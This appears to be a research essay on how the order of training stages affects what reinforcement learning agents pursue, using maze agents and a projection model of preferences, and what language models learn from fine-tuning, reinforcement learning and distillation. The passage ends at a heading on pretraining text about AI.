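Even when the mix of training situations stays fixed, an agent can seem to pursue different goals in sequence. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse in a version of the corner game without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first moved up and left at random. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went directly to the cheese.

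Their theory explains this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. An idealised learner prefers a simple policy until it has seen enough episodes to justify a more complex one. The switch comes after n episodes, where

n / log n = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is how much more complex the cheese-seeking policy is, and δG is how much more regret the corner-seeking policy has. δG is roughly proportional to the share of mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so making those mazes ten times rarer should make the switch take a little more than ten times as long. The experiments confirmed that agents learn in stages of increasing complexity, but the formula describes an idealised learner and may not predict the timing in a real network. The formula fits the dish game, where random training eventually worked despite a low share of distinguishing levels. It also suggests that an adversary could help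 just by making those levels more common, regardless of their order.

The best comparison of adaptive curricula with fixed mixes comes from robotics. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula. Each level was a patch of terrain with features such as slopes, stairs and gaps, and a robot succeeded if it covered a set distance without falling. Each robot trained for the same number of steps under every curriculum. The table gives success rates for two robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and on kinds of terrain that no curriculum had used.

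| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, new kinds | Barkour, random | Barkour, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Fixed mix, easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Fixed mix, all difficulties | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

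Much of the benefit came from a better fixed mix of difficulties. On new kinds of terrain, training Go1 on all difficulties instead of only full difficulty raised its success rate by 12.3 percentage points, about four-fifths of the gain from the curriculum in the last row. For Barkour, the share was a little under three-fifths. The rest could come from the order of training, or from the adaptive curriculum settling on a mix that suited the robot better, since no fixed mix copied the one it used. No single curriculum was best on every robot. The experiment measured walking ability, so it can't show which goal an agent would pursue.

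Which levels the adversary picks may matter more than how it ranks them. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) found that choosing levels only for being unlike earlier ones sometimes worked as well as choosing by regret, or better. Combining novelty with regret worked best, but the result suggests that part of the benefit of regret-based training comes from wider coverage. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a designed series of six environments with random series of the same length. Agents trained on the designed series always succeeded at the final task. No random series matched this, even when sorted by complexity, so the choice of environments mattered, not only their order.

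Order can still have an effect when the material is the same. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), agents trained on the same segments of a game level in different orders. They won 94.7% of the time with the original order, which starts with an easy segment, and 89.0% on average with ten random orders. One random order reached 95.2%, while another, identical except that two neighbouring segments were swapped, reached 64.5%, with one of its five runs failing badly. With so few runs per order, a single failure can be mistaken for an effect of order. The agents' goal also stayed the same throughout, whereas Brown and Young changed it between stages.

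## How goals learned in sequence combine

An agent rewarded for one goal and then for another might drop the first goal, keep it, or end up with a mixture. Some alignment researchers expect early goals to last, because later rewards mostly reinforce whatever the agent already does to earn them. If they are right, the choice of first goal matters a great deal. Brown and Young tested this with 298 small maze agents and built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

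### One object, then another

Each agent sees its maze as a picture and moves one square at a time. Somewhere in the maze is an object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. Every episode has a new maze, so the agent can't memorise a route.

The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the other 190 agents, some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

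In the test, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair.

This experiment compares mastering goal A before goal B with mastering B before A. Each stage trained the agent to reach one kind of object reliably, so the experiment does not test exploration-first training.

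### What the agents preferred

Training an agent on a single object doesn't ensure that it will choose consistently between two unfamiliar ones. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. If an agent picks blue crosses over red rings 73% of the time, and red rings over green diamonds 73% of the time, it should pick blue crosses over green diamonds 88% of the time. Such scores can't describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses.

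The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favorite 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any color to other red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only slightly preferred diamonds.

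Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, although the second 3 million steps of training contained neither. Across the two-stage agents generally, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents whose first goal had a different feature instead.

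When both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned a weaker preference for the feature that was new in the second goal. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on a red cross. The second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red.

The learning curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some agents it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature they were already seeking. An agent that goes to anything red will find a red cross without learning anything about crosses. This resembles gradient starvation.

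### Each stage as a projection

Brown and Young's model gives each color and shape a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its two features. If there is only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).

Training increases

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is the entropy, which is largest when p is 50%, so it keeps the model from becoming completely certain. The constant τ sets how much the entropy counts. Differentiating gives

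dJ/dv = (1 − τv) p (1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, training raises the goal's value v when it is below 1/τ and lowers it when it is above. The value therefore settles at a target T = 1/τ.

Now let w be the list of feature values, and let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for each one it lacks, so that v = φ·w. If every feature is equally salient, meaning equally easy to learn, then training changes the goal's color and shape by the same amount and leaves everything else alone. It stops when φ·w = T, which gives

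w_new = w + [(T − φ·w) / |φ|²] φ.

An object has two features, so |φ|² is 2, and the formula splits the shortfall equally between them. With three features, the value lists that give the goal its target value form a plane, and the formula projects w onto that plane, meaning it moves w to the nearest point on it. Each new stage projects w onto a new plane, starting from where the last stage left it.

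Suppose all values start at zero and the target is 1. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 0.5 each. A red plus then already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training on it adds only the remaining 0.5, so red rises to 0.75 and plus to 0.25.

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of a red cross | Value of a red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plus only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
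| Red cross, then red plus | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both until both reach the target | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

After the second row's training, the agent prefers crosses although it was last trained on a plus. Cross has kept all its value because nothing in the second stage affected it. Red is stronger than it was after one stage, and plus has half the value it would have had without the first stage. The preference for crosses is mild, since with a difference of 0.25 the agent would choose the red cross in about 56% of the episodes in which it reached either object.

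Order makes no difference in the model if the goals share no feature. Training on a red cross and a blue plus, in either order, leaves all four features at 0.5, because neither stage changes the value of the other stage's goal. Brown and Young's agents fit this prediction. Reversing the stages often had a large effect when the goals shared a feature, but no strong effect when they didn't.

Real features aren't equally salient. In the version fitted to all the agents, each feature has its own learning speed, and training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of others. The fitted target is 1.43, and the agents start with a slight tendency to avoid objects. With these numbers, the projection formula gives cross a value of 1.33 and plus 0.57 after training on a red cross and then a red plus. In the reverse order, plus gets 1.07 and cross 0.54. Crosses are more salient than pluses,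 but the shape learned first still has the higher value in both orders, by a wider margin than in the simple example.

Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. If an experimenter pairs a light with food and later presents a tone with the light before the food, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns only from the difference between the reward it expects and the one it gets. In the maze, red takes the place of the light. It only partly blocks learning about the plus, because it shared the value with the cross in the first stage.

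### Going back to the first goal

Brown and Young stopped after two stages, but the model can run for longer. If the trainer returns to the red cross in a third stage, the red cross's value of 1.25 is above the target, so red and cross each fall by 0.125. A fourth stage on the red plus raises red and plus by 0.0625 each. The difference between cross and plus is 0.5 after the first stage, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. It halves every time but never changes sign, so the agent still slightly prefers the shape it learned first, even just after a stage on the plus.

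The values approach those in the last row of the table, which is also where the agent would end up by training on both goals mixed together. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved a general version of this. They studied linear models that learn tasks one after another, each until the error is zero, and showed that each task acts as a projection. When two tasks alternate, the squared distance to the smallest solution that fits both is, after k stages, at most

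(cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹

times its starting value, where θ is the smallest nonzero angle between the tasks. Two objects that share one of their two features are 60° apart, so cos²θ is ¼ and the distance halves at each stage.

Evron and colleagues also proved that learning a second task leaves the first intact for every possible set of correct answers only if every angle between the two tasks is 0° or 90°. After one pass through both tasks, forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles. After many passes, it is greatest when the tasks are nearly identical, because each stage corrects little of the remaining error.

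In the maze model, "forgetting" the red cross oddly means that its value has drifted above its target, so the agent's preference for it is stronger than training on it alone would have produced. Only the entropy term brings the value back down in the model, and this is probably the model's least reliable part. A real agent that already reaches every red cross has little to gain from a weaker preference for them, so alternating the goals might remove an early preference much more slowly than the model predicts.

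A distractor could do it faster. When a maze contains both a goal and a distractor, and the goal is still below its target, training changes the feature values in proportion to

(1 − p_goal) φ_goal − p_distractor φ_distractor.

Suppose the second stage rewards the red plus but leaves an unrewarded red cross in the maze. The plus shape gains value and the cross shape loses it, while red changes only in proportion to 1 − p_goal − p_distractor, the chance that the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of them, almost all the learning is about shape. Adding the red cross is the same remedy as adding mazes with the cheese away from the corner, since in both cases the agent misses reward if it follows its old preference. Brown and Young's results give some reason to trust the model here, because a version fitted only to agents that had never encountered a distractor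 still predicted the preferences of agents that had.

### How large is the effect of order?

Brown and Young compared their full model with simpler ones that leave out part of the training history. One leaves out the order of the two stages, as if they had happened together. Another includes only the last stage. The table gives each model's average error in predicting how often an agent reaches the first object, the second or neither, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

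| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Remembers only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Treats all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

In the first column, order seems almost irrelevant. A model that ignores order loses only about 1% of the full model's improvement over guessing, while one that ignores the first stage altogether loses about 24%. What an agent learned early matters much more than whether it learned it first or second. Brown and Young acknowledge this and suggest that their model may not fully capture how order works.

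I would expect a small difference here even if the model were exactly right about order, so

 the first column is a weak test. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 had the same goal twice, and the model predicts no effect of order for any of them. Even for an agent trained on a red cross and a red plus, only 16 of the 276 test pairs set a cross directly against a plus. An average over all agents and pairs therefore dilutes an effect that can decide particular choices.

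The second column gives a cleaner comparison because the first two models are identical when fitted to one-stage agents, which have no order to ignore. Any difference in how well they predict two-stage agents therefore comes from how they combine the stages. Ignoring order loses about 9% of the improvement over guessing, and remembering only the last stage loses about 41%. Order still matters much less than content, but its effect is no longer negligible.

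Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Even when Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, the best any such model could do, the error was 0.1247. Giving every object its own value for each agent lowered the error to 0.0921. Some agents may have learned to like red crosses in particular, beyond liking red things and crosses.

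### One run per agent

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single random seed. They argue that the many combinations of colors and shapes serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, such as the finding that early goals persist, but less convincing for the effect of order. Blue objects never appeared as second goals, so only the eight red and black objects can be compared in both orders. These objects form 28 pairs. Sixteen of the pairs share a feature, and only six of those 16 have a cross in exactly one of the two goals.

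Random seeds can strongly affect preferences of this kind. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They then gave the agents a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although most were equally good at getting around the maze. In another experiment, only one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A single pair of agents trained in opposite orders could easily differ this much by chance.

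The same study gives reason for caution about the finding that shape outweighs color. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line reliably chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way computers store images, as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel, and its later preferences depend partly on which one it used. Brown and Young avoided this ambiguity by using red, blue and green objects, each stored in a single channel. Their result may still depend on the drawings, since each shape was only 16 pixels wide, and on the type of network, which is known to favor shape when it classifies images.

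The experiments that found orderly preferences used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, so agents in other environments may have less orderly preferences. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because an agent that chooses one object 60% of the time and another 40% can still have coherent preference scores. But scores that predict choices well on average don't explain why an agent chose differently in two similar mazes.

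### Other evidence on combining goals

Nobody seems to have repeated Brown and Young's experiment with more seeds or more stages, but a different method also suggests that goals can be added together. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game of gathering resources and fighting monsters. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

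Each copy learned its new task separately, so this result supports the idea that goals can combine but doesn't show whether order matters. It also suggests a modest reading of the word "goal", because the researcher found no sign that the agent represented its goals internally or planned toward them, and thinks the transplanted weights strengthened something more like reflexes. Brown and Young's scores are compatible with this reading, since an agent drawn to red things and crosses would have coherent preferences without any plan.

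Training can reinforce a feature that doesn't cause the reward. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait, which had no effect on reward, became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. Training reinforces red in a similar way when every rewarded cross is red.

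For longer sequences of goals, the best guide so far is the mathematics of linear regression. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which each task is similar to the one before, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the others. A model that sees each task in such a sequence once forgets almost everything it learned earlier. Repeating the tasks in a cycle or in random order prevents this, and *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows that random order prevents it even without repetition as the number of tasks grows. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues always chose the task least like the last one. This reduced the average error faster than random order in their experiments, but they proved that it can fail catastrophically if each task comes up only once.

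The projection model also predicts that the order of narrow and varied training makes no difference if both stages run to completion. Suppose one stage rewards only the red plus, while the other rewards all 12 objects, each in its own mazes, until every one reaches the target. With equal saliency and a target of 1, the varied stage gives each color a value of 4/7 and each shape 3/7, so the agent values all 12 objects equally. These values are the same if the narrow stage comes first. If it comes second, it changes nothing because the red plus is already at its target. Order would matter only if training stopped early or if real networks depart from the model, and an experiment with these two stages could test whether it does.

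## The order of training stages and what language models can do

Brown and Young's agents changed goals between stages, but the training method stayed the same. Developers of language models usually change the method too. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, then use supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's answers. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline, with one stage of fine-tuning followed by four of reinforcement learning. The first of the four used mathematics and puzzles, and rewards for following instructions and pleasing users came last.

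### Why the stages can't simply be swapped

Fine-tuning on questions x with example answers y lowers

−Σ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The examples stay the same whatever the model currently does. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of answers the model writes itself, so any earlier stage that changes those answers also changes the data for this one.

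In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer with reward r gets an "advantage" of

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right and get a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

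*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses success rates to explain why fine-tuning should come first. A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 20%, about 83% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers.

Fine-tuning can also make a useful method too rare for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Suppose a model uses an especially reliable method in 10% of its answers. A group of eight answers will include that method at least once 57% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning a good chance to strengthen it. If the worked examples all use another method, fine-tuning might cut its share to 0.1%, and it will then hardly ever appear. Reversing the stages wouldn't necessarily preserve the method, because the same examples would train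 the model away from it after reinforcement learning had strengthened it.

### Does imitation only memorize?

In the best-known comparison of the two methods, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to say "left" or "right" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule.

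Chu and colleagues started both methods from the same fine-tuned model and gave them the same amount of computation. The table shows success rates in unfamiliar conditions. For the new directions, it shows the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
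| Pictures of red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

This comparison tests methods rather than orders, because reinforcement learning always followed some fine-tuning in it. Two further experiments are more informative about order. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning in the card game, every reinforcement learning run failed, because the model's output rambled and the scoring program couldn't find an answer to reward. When they started from a model that had had too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its ability to follow new rules.

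Later studies dispute the claim that fine-tuning can only memorize. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin (2025) attributes much of the failure to using the same instructions throughout training, which lets a model ignore them. With varied instructions and examples that included the reasoning steps, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

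Training length also affects generalization. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on long solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on graduate-level science questions. One pass through 20,000 examples raised its score from 44.1% to 46.8%, while eight passes through 2,500 examples, with the same number and size of updates, raised it to 59.9%. Performance outside mathematics typically fell early in training and then rose above its starting level, so a test after a short run could make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Weaker models gained little or nothing, and training on poor solutions hurt performance.

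*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with out-of-distribution performance peaking early in fine-tuning and then falling. Reinforcement learning restored the lost ability, but not if fine-tuning had gone on too long. Differences in the training data and settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used long solutions with verified answers, and saw broad overfitting only when they combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 passes through the data.

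The amount of data can also make the comparison unfair. In a typical experiment, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts per problem, while fine-tuning uses only one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one answer per problem led to a lower score, but fine-tuning on about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, led to roughly the same score as reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, though they may have contained useful steps.

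The best fine-tuned model beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from another copy of the model, which had first explored through reinforcement learning. So the result is good evidence that imitation can pass on general skills, but much weaker evidence that a developer could do without reinforcement learning.

Answer format may also explain some of these differences. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have up to ten options, Hou and colleagues' starting model scored 9.2%, one fine-tuned version scored 1.1%, and the reinforcement learning version scored 45.7%. Because 1.1% is far worse than guessing, that fine-tuned version probably gave many answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

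### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both orders directly in *SRFT*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
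| Reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning | 37.4 |

Putting reinforcement learning first lowered the score by 15 points. Limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the model's outputs raised the score only to 38.3. Recency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning had overwritten the first stage, the model should have ended up near 47.3, the score for fine-tuning alone. Fu and colleagues think reinforcement learning had reduced the model's plasticity. After reinforcement learning, the model gave almost the same answer every time. Fine-tuning then made the outputs much more random, and this randomness stopped falling after about 90 steps.

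That's plausible, but other settings might have repaired some of the damage, as resetting the learning rate did in Pawlak's image networks. The two orders also didn't end with an identical phase, and all five benchmarks were in mathematics. The experiment shows that this order can badly harm a model's skill at what it practised, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

A milder version of exploration first skips fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained these copies with reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning, or with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, until progress stopped. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the copy saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18% on grade-school mathematics.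 For copies saved at 10 billion tokens or later, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although it used no worked solutions.

It did less well on competition problems. Pretraining a model four times as large didn't increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining did increase it, so exploration apparently requires some prior knowledge.

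The order also affected how varied the model's answers were, which Bansal and colleagues measured by the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised accuracy on a single attempt but slightly lowered this chance, while reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first raised both. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning limits later exploration. However, fine-tuning had already produced a large gain on the 32-attempt measure, so the direct route had more room to improve, and the different recipes ended up about level on it.

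Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's old abilities. It left scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. This doesn't show that the model applied its new abilities more widely.

There are reasons not to take these results as a general argument for exploring first. Some runs that started before 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main results exclude them. A fifth of the pretraining text was mathematics, and the mixture also included a collection of instructions with answers, so the model had already learned a good deal by imitation. This may help explain why reinforcement learning worked here without fine-tuning but failed for Chu and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues also rewarded the model for using the right answer format.

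Developers can combine the two methods instead of choosing an order. Fu and colleagues trained with both at once and reached 59.1 on their mathematics benchmarks. Bansal and colleagues averaged the two kinds of update at each step. This gave the best results when the model had 32 attempts but lower accuracy when it had only one. Bansal and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Limozin and colleagues, who found that several combined methods had looked good in comparison with badly implemented fine-tuning, and that a correct implementation of the usual sequence could match or beat them.

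### A better score can be a worse starting point

In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model with the highest score after one training stage can be a very poor one to take into the next. They added a third method, on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model provides a correction at every token. This method trains the student on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, but moves it toward another source's way of answering, as fine-tuning does. The main student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 14 billion, and the tests were six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

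In the first case, distillation made a stronger student worse. Without preparation, the student peaked at 33.6% during distillation and then fell to 29.2%. Briefly fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers beforehand raised the result to about 35% and prevented the fall. Reinforcement learning prepared the student much better by the usual measure, bringing it to 38.5%, within four points of the teacher, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%.

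The student performed about as well as it would have without any preparation, so distillation may just have erased what reinforcement learning had taught it. Fu and colleagues' model did much worse than one trained only with fine-tuning, which is harder to explain by forgetting alone. Both results are reasons to avoid following reinforcement learning with imitation of another model, but they may have different causes.

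In the second case, reinforcement learning raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and the best score of its students rose from 33.6% to as much as 43.7%. A teacher fine-tuned on its own correct answers didn't improve, and its students improved little, if at all. Using a larger teacher was a poor substitute for this training. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with one of 32 billion lowered the student's score from 32.7% to 29.3%. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether reinforcement learning would produce a better teacher than fine-tuning if both teachers were equally accurate, because only reinforcement learning made the teacher more accurate.

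In the third case, students with similar scores responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning stage. Some had been fine-tuned and others distilled, and the fine-tuned students started slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled students scored 38.5 to 43.1% and the fine-tuned ones 33.4 to 36.8%. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation had prepared the students for reinforcement learning by training them on their own answers. The variety of the students' outputs doesn't explain the gap, because it overlapped a lot between the two groups at the start.

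Stopping distillation in time also mattered. The student that switched to reinforcement learning after 50 steps, when its score peaked, reached 43.1%. Students that switched later, after their scores had started to fall, never fully caught up.

*PriFT* (2026) describes a similar problem within fine-tuning. A variant called DFT produced a better model than standard fine-tuning, but that model then gained less from reinforcement learning. The safest way to choose between two versions of an early stage is therefore to run at least a short version of the next stage on both. Han and colleagues' results on weight decay support doing the same for pretraining.

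### Successes first, failures later

Order can matter within reinforcement learning too. In *From Imitation to Discrimination*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed when a model learns from its failures. They first trained only on answers with a positive advantage, which reinforced what had worked, and added answers with a negative advantage after a set point. Advantage estimates are noisy early in training, and leaving out the negative ones makes the updates steadier. But it also biases the updates, so the negative ones have to be included later.

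This raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.9 to 52.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Three other algorithms gained 1.7 to 3.2 points. On a smaller set of benchmarks, the method also did better than sorting the problems from easy to hard.

Yang and colleagues found that bringing in failures about 20 to 30% of the way through training worked best on two competition tests, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions). The improvement on AIME 2024, from 16.7% to 20.0%, is only one more correct answer, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact timing.

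The models also did better on two science tests, although they had trained only on mathematics. They gained 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge, which has school-level questions, and 6.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more interesting, but the test has only 198 questions, so the gain is about 12 more correct answers.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of amount, because a model that skips failures at the start learns from fewer of them overall. A fairer control would leave out the same number of failures at random points or at the end. Yang and colleagues compare their method to the way children imitate before they learn from correction, but the experiment doesn't test that comparison.

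### Reasoning and specialist text in pretraining

Developers often save their most valuable data for the end of training. For example, a company with a small collection of chemistry texts might fine-tune an existing model on them. But a model fine-tuned only on those texts soon starts to memorize them and forget other things. If the company can afford to pretrain a model, it can mix the texts into the general data, where the model can train on them many times before it overfits. The model then needs less adjustment in fine-tuning. This works less well for very small collections, because a long pretraining run would repeat them too often. It can be better to add those late in pretraining.

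In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of early exposure to reasoning data. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model got no reasoning data. For the others, a fifth of the text was worked solutions from a broad collection of mixed quality, a narrow collection of high quality, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on the narrow collection, and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning.

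| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Narrow | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
| Broad | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Each stage had its own set of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. Akter and colleagues write that the early advantage grew at every stage, but the different tests make that hard to judge. In these figures, the gap between the first and last rows is a little smaller after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, though it did not disappear.

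Akter and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning data for the first model, which had seen no reasoning data in pretraining, to see if it could catch up. It scored 34.0, still below the weakest of the other models. They take this as proof that later training can't make up for a weak foundation. The result doesn't quite show that, because the other models had trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, counting repeats, and doubling the fine-tuning data may not have been enough to make up the difference.

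The last two rows avoid this problem, since both models got the same amount of reasoning data in pretraining. Their scores were level after pretraining, but the model that had seen both collections was more than four points ahead after fine-tuning. This looks like another case where models with equal scores differ in their readiness for the next stage. But that model had already seen the fine-tuning examples in pretraining, so a simpler explanation may be that it got more practice on them.

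The most helpful kind of data depended on the training stage. Models pretrained on the broad collection scored about nine points higher than those pretrained on the narrow one. In fine-tuning, the narrow collection helped more. Models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the narrow collection and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the broad one. In terms of variety, this favors an exploration-first order, with a wide range of problems early and a smaller set of carefully worked ones later.

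## The order of training stages and what language models value

If reasoning examples in pretraining still help a model after fine-tuning, pretraining text about good and bad behavior might also have a lasting effect on its values. Researchers can't observe these values directly, so they infer them from what a model does, such as which action it picks in a story, which requests it refuses or whose opinions it repeats.

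### What pretraining text says about AI

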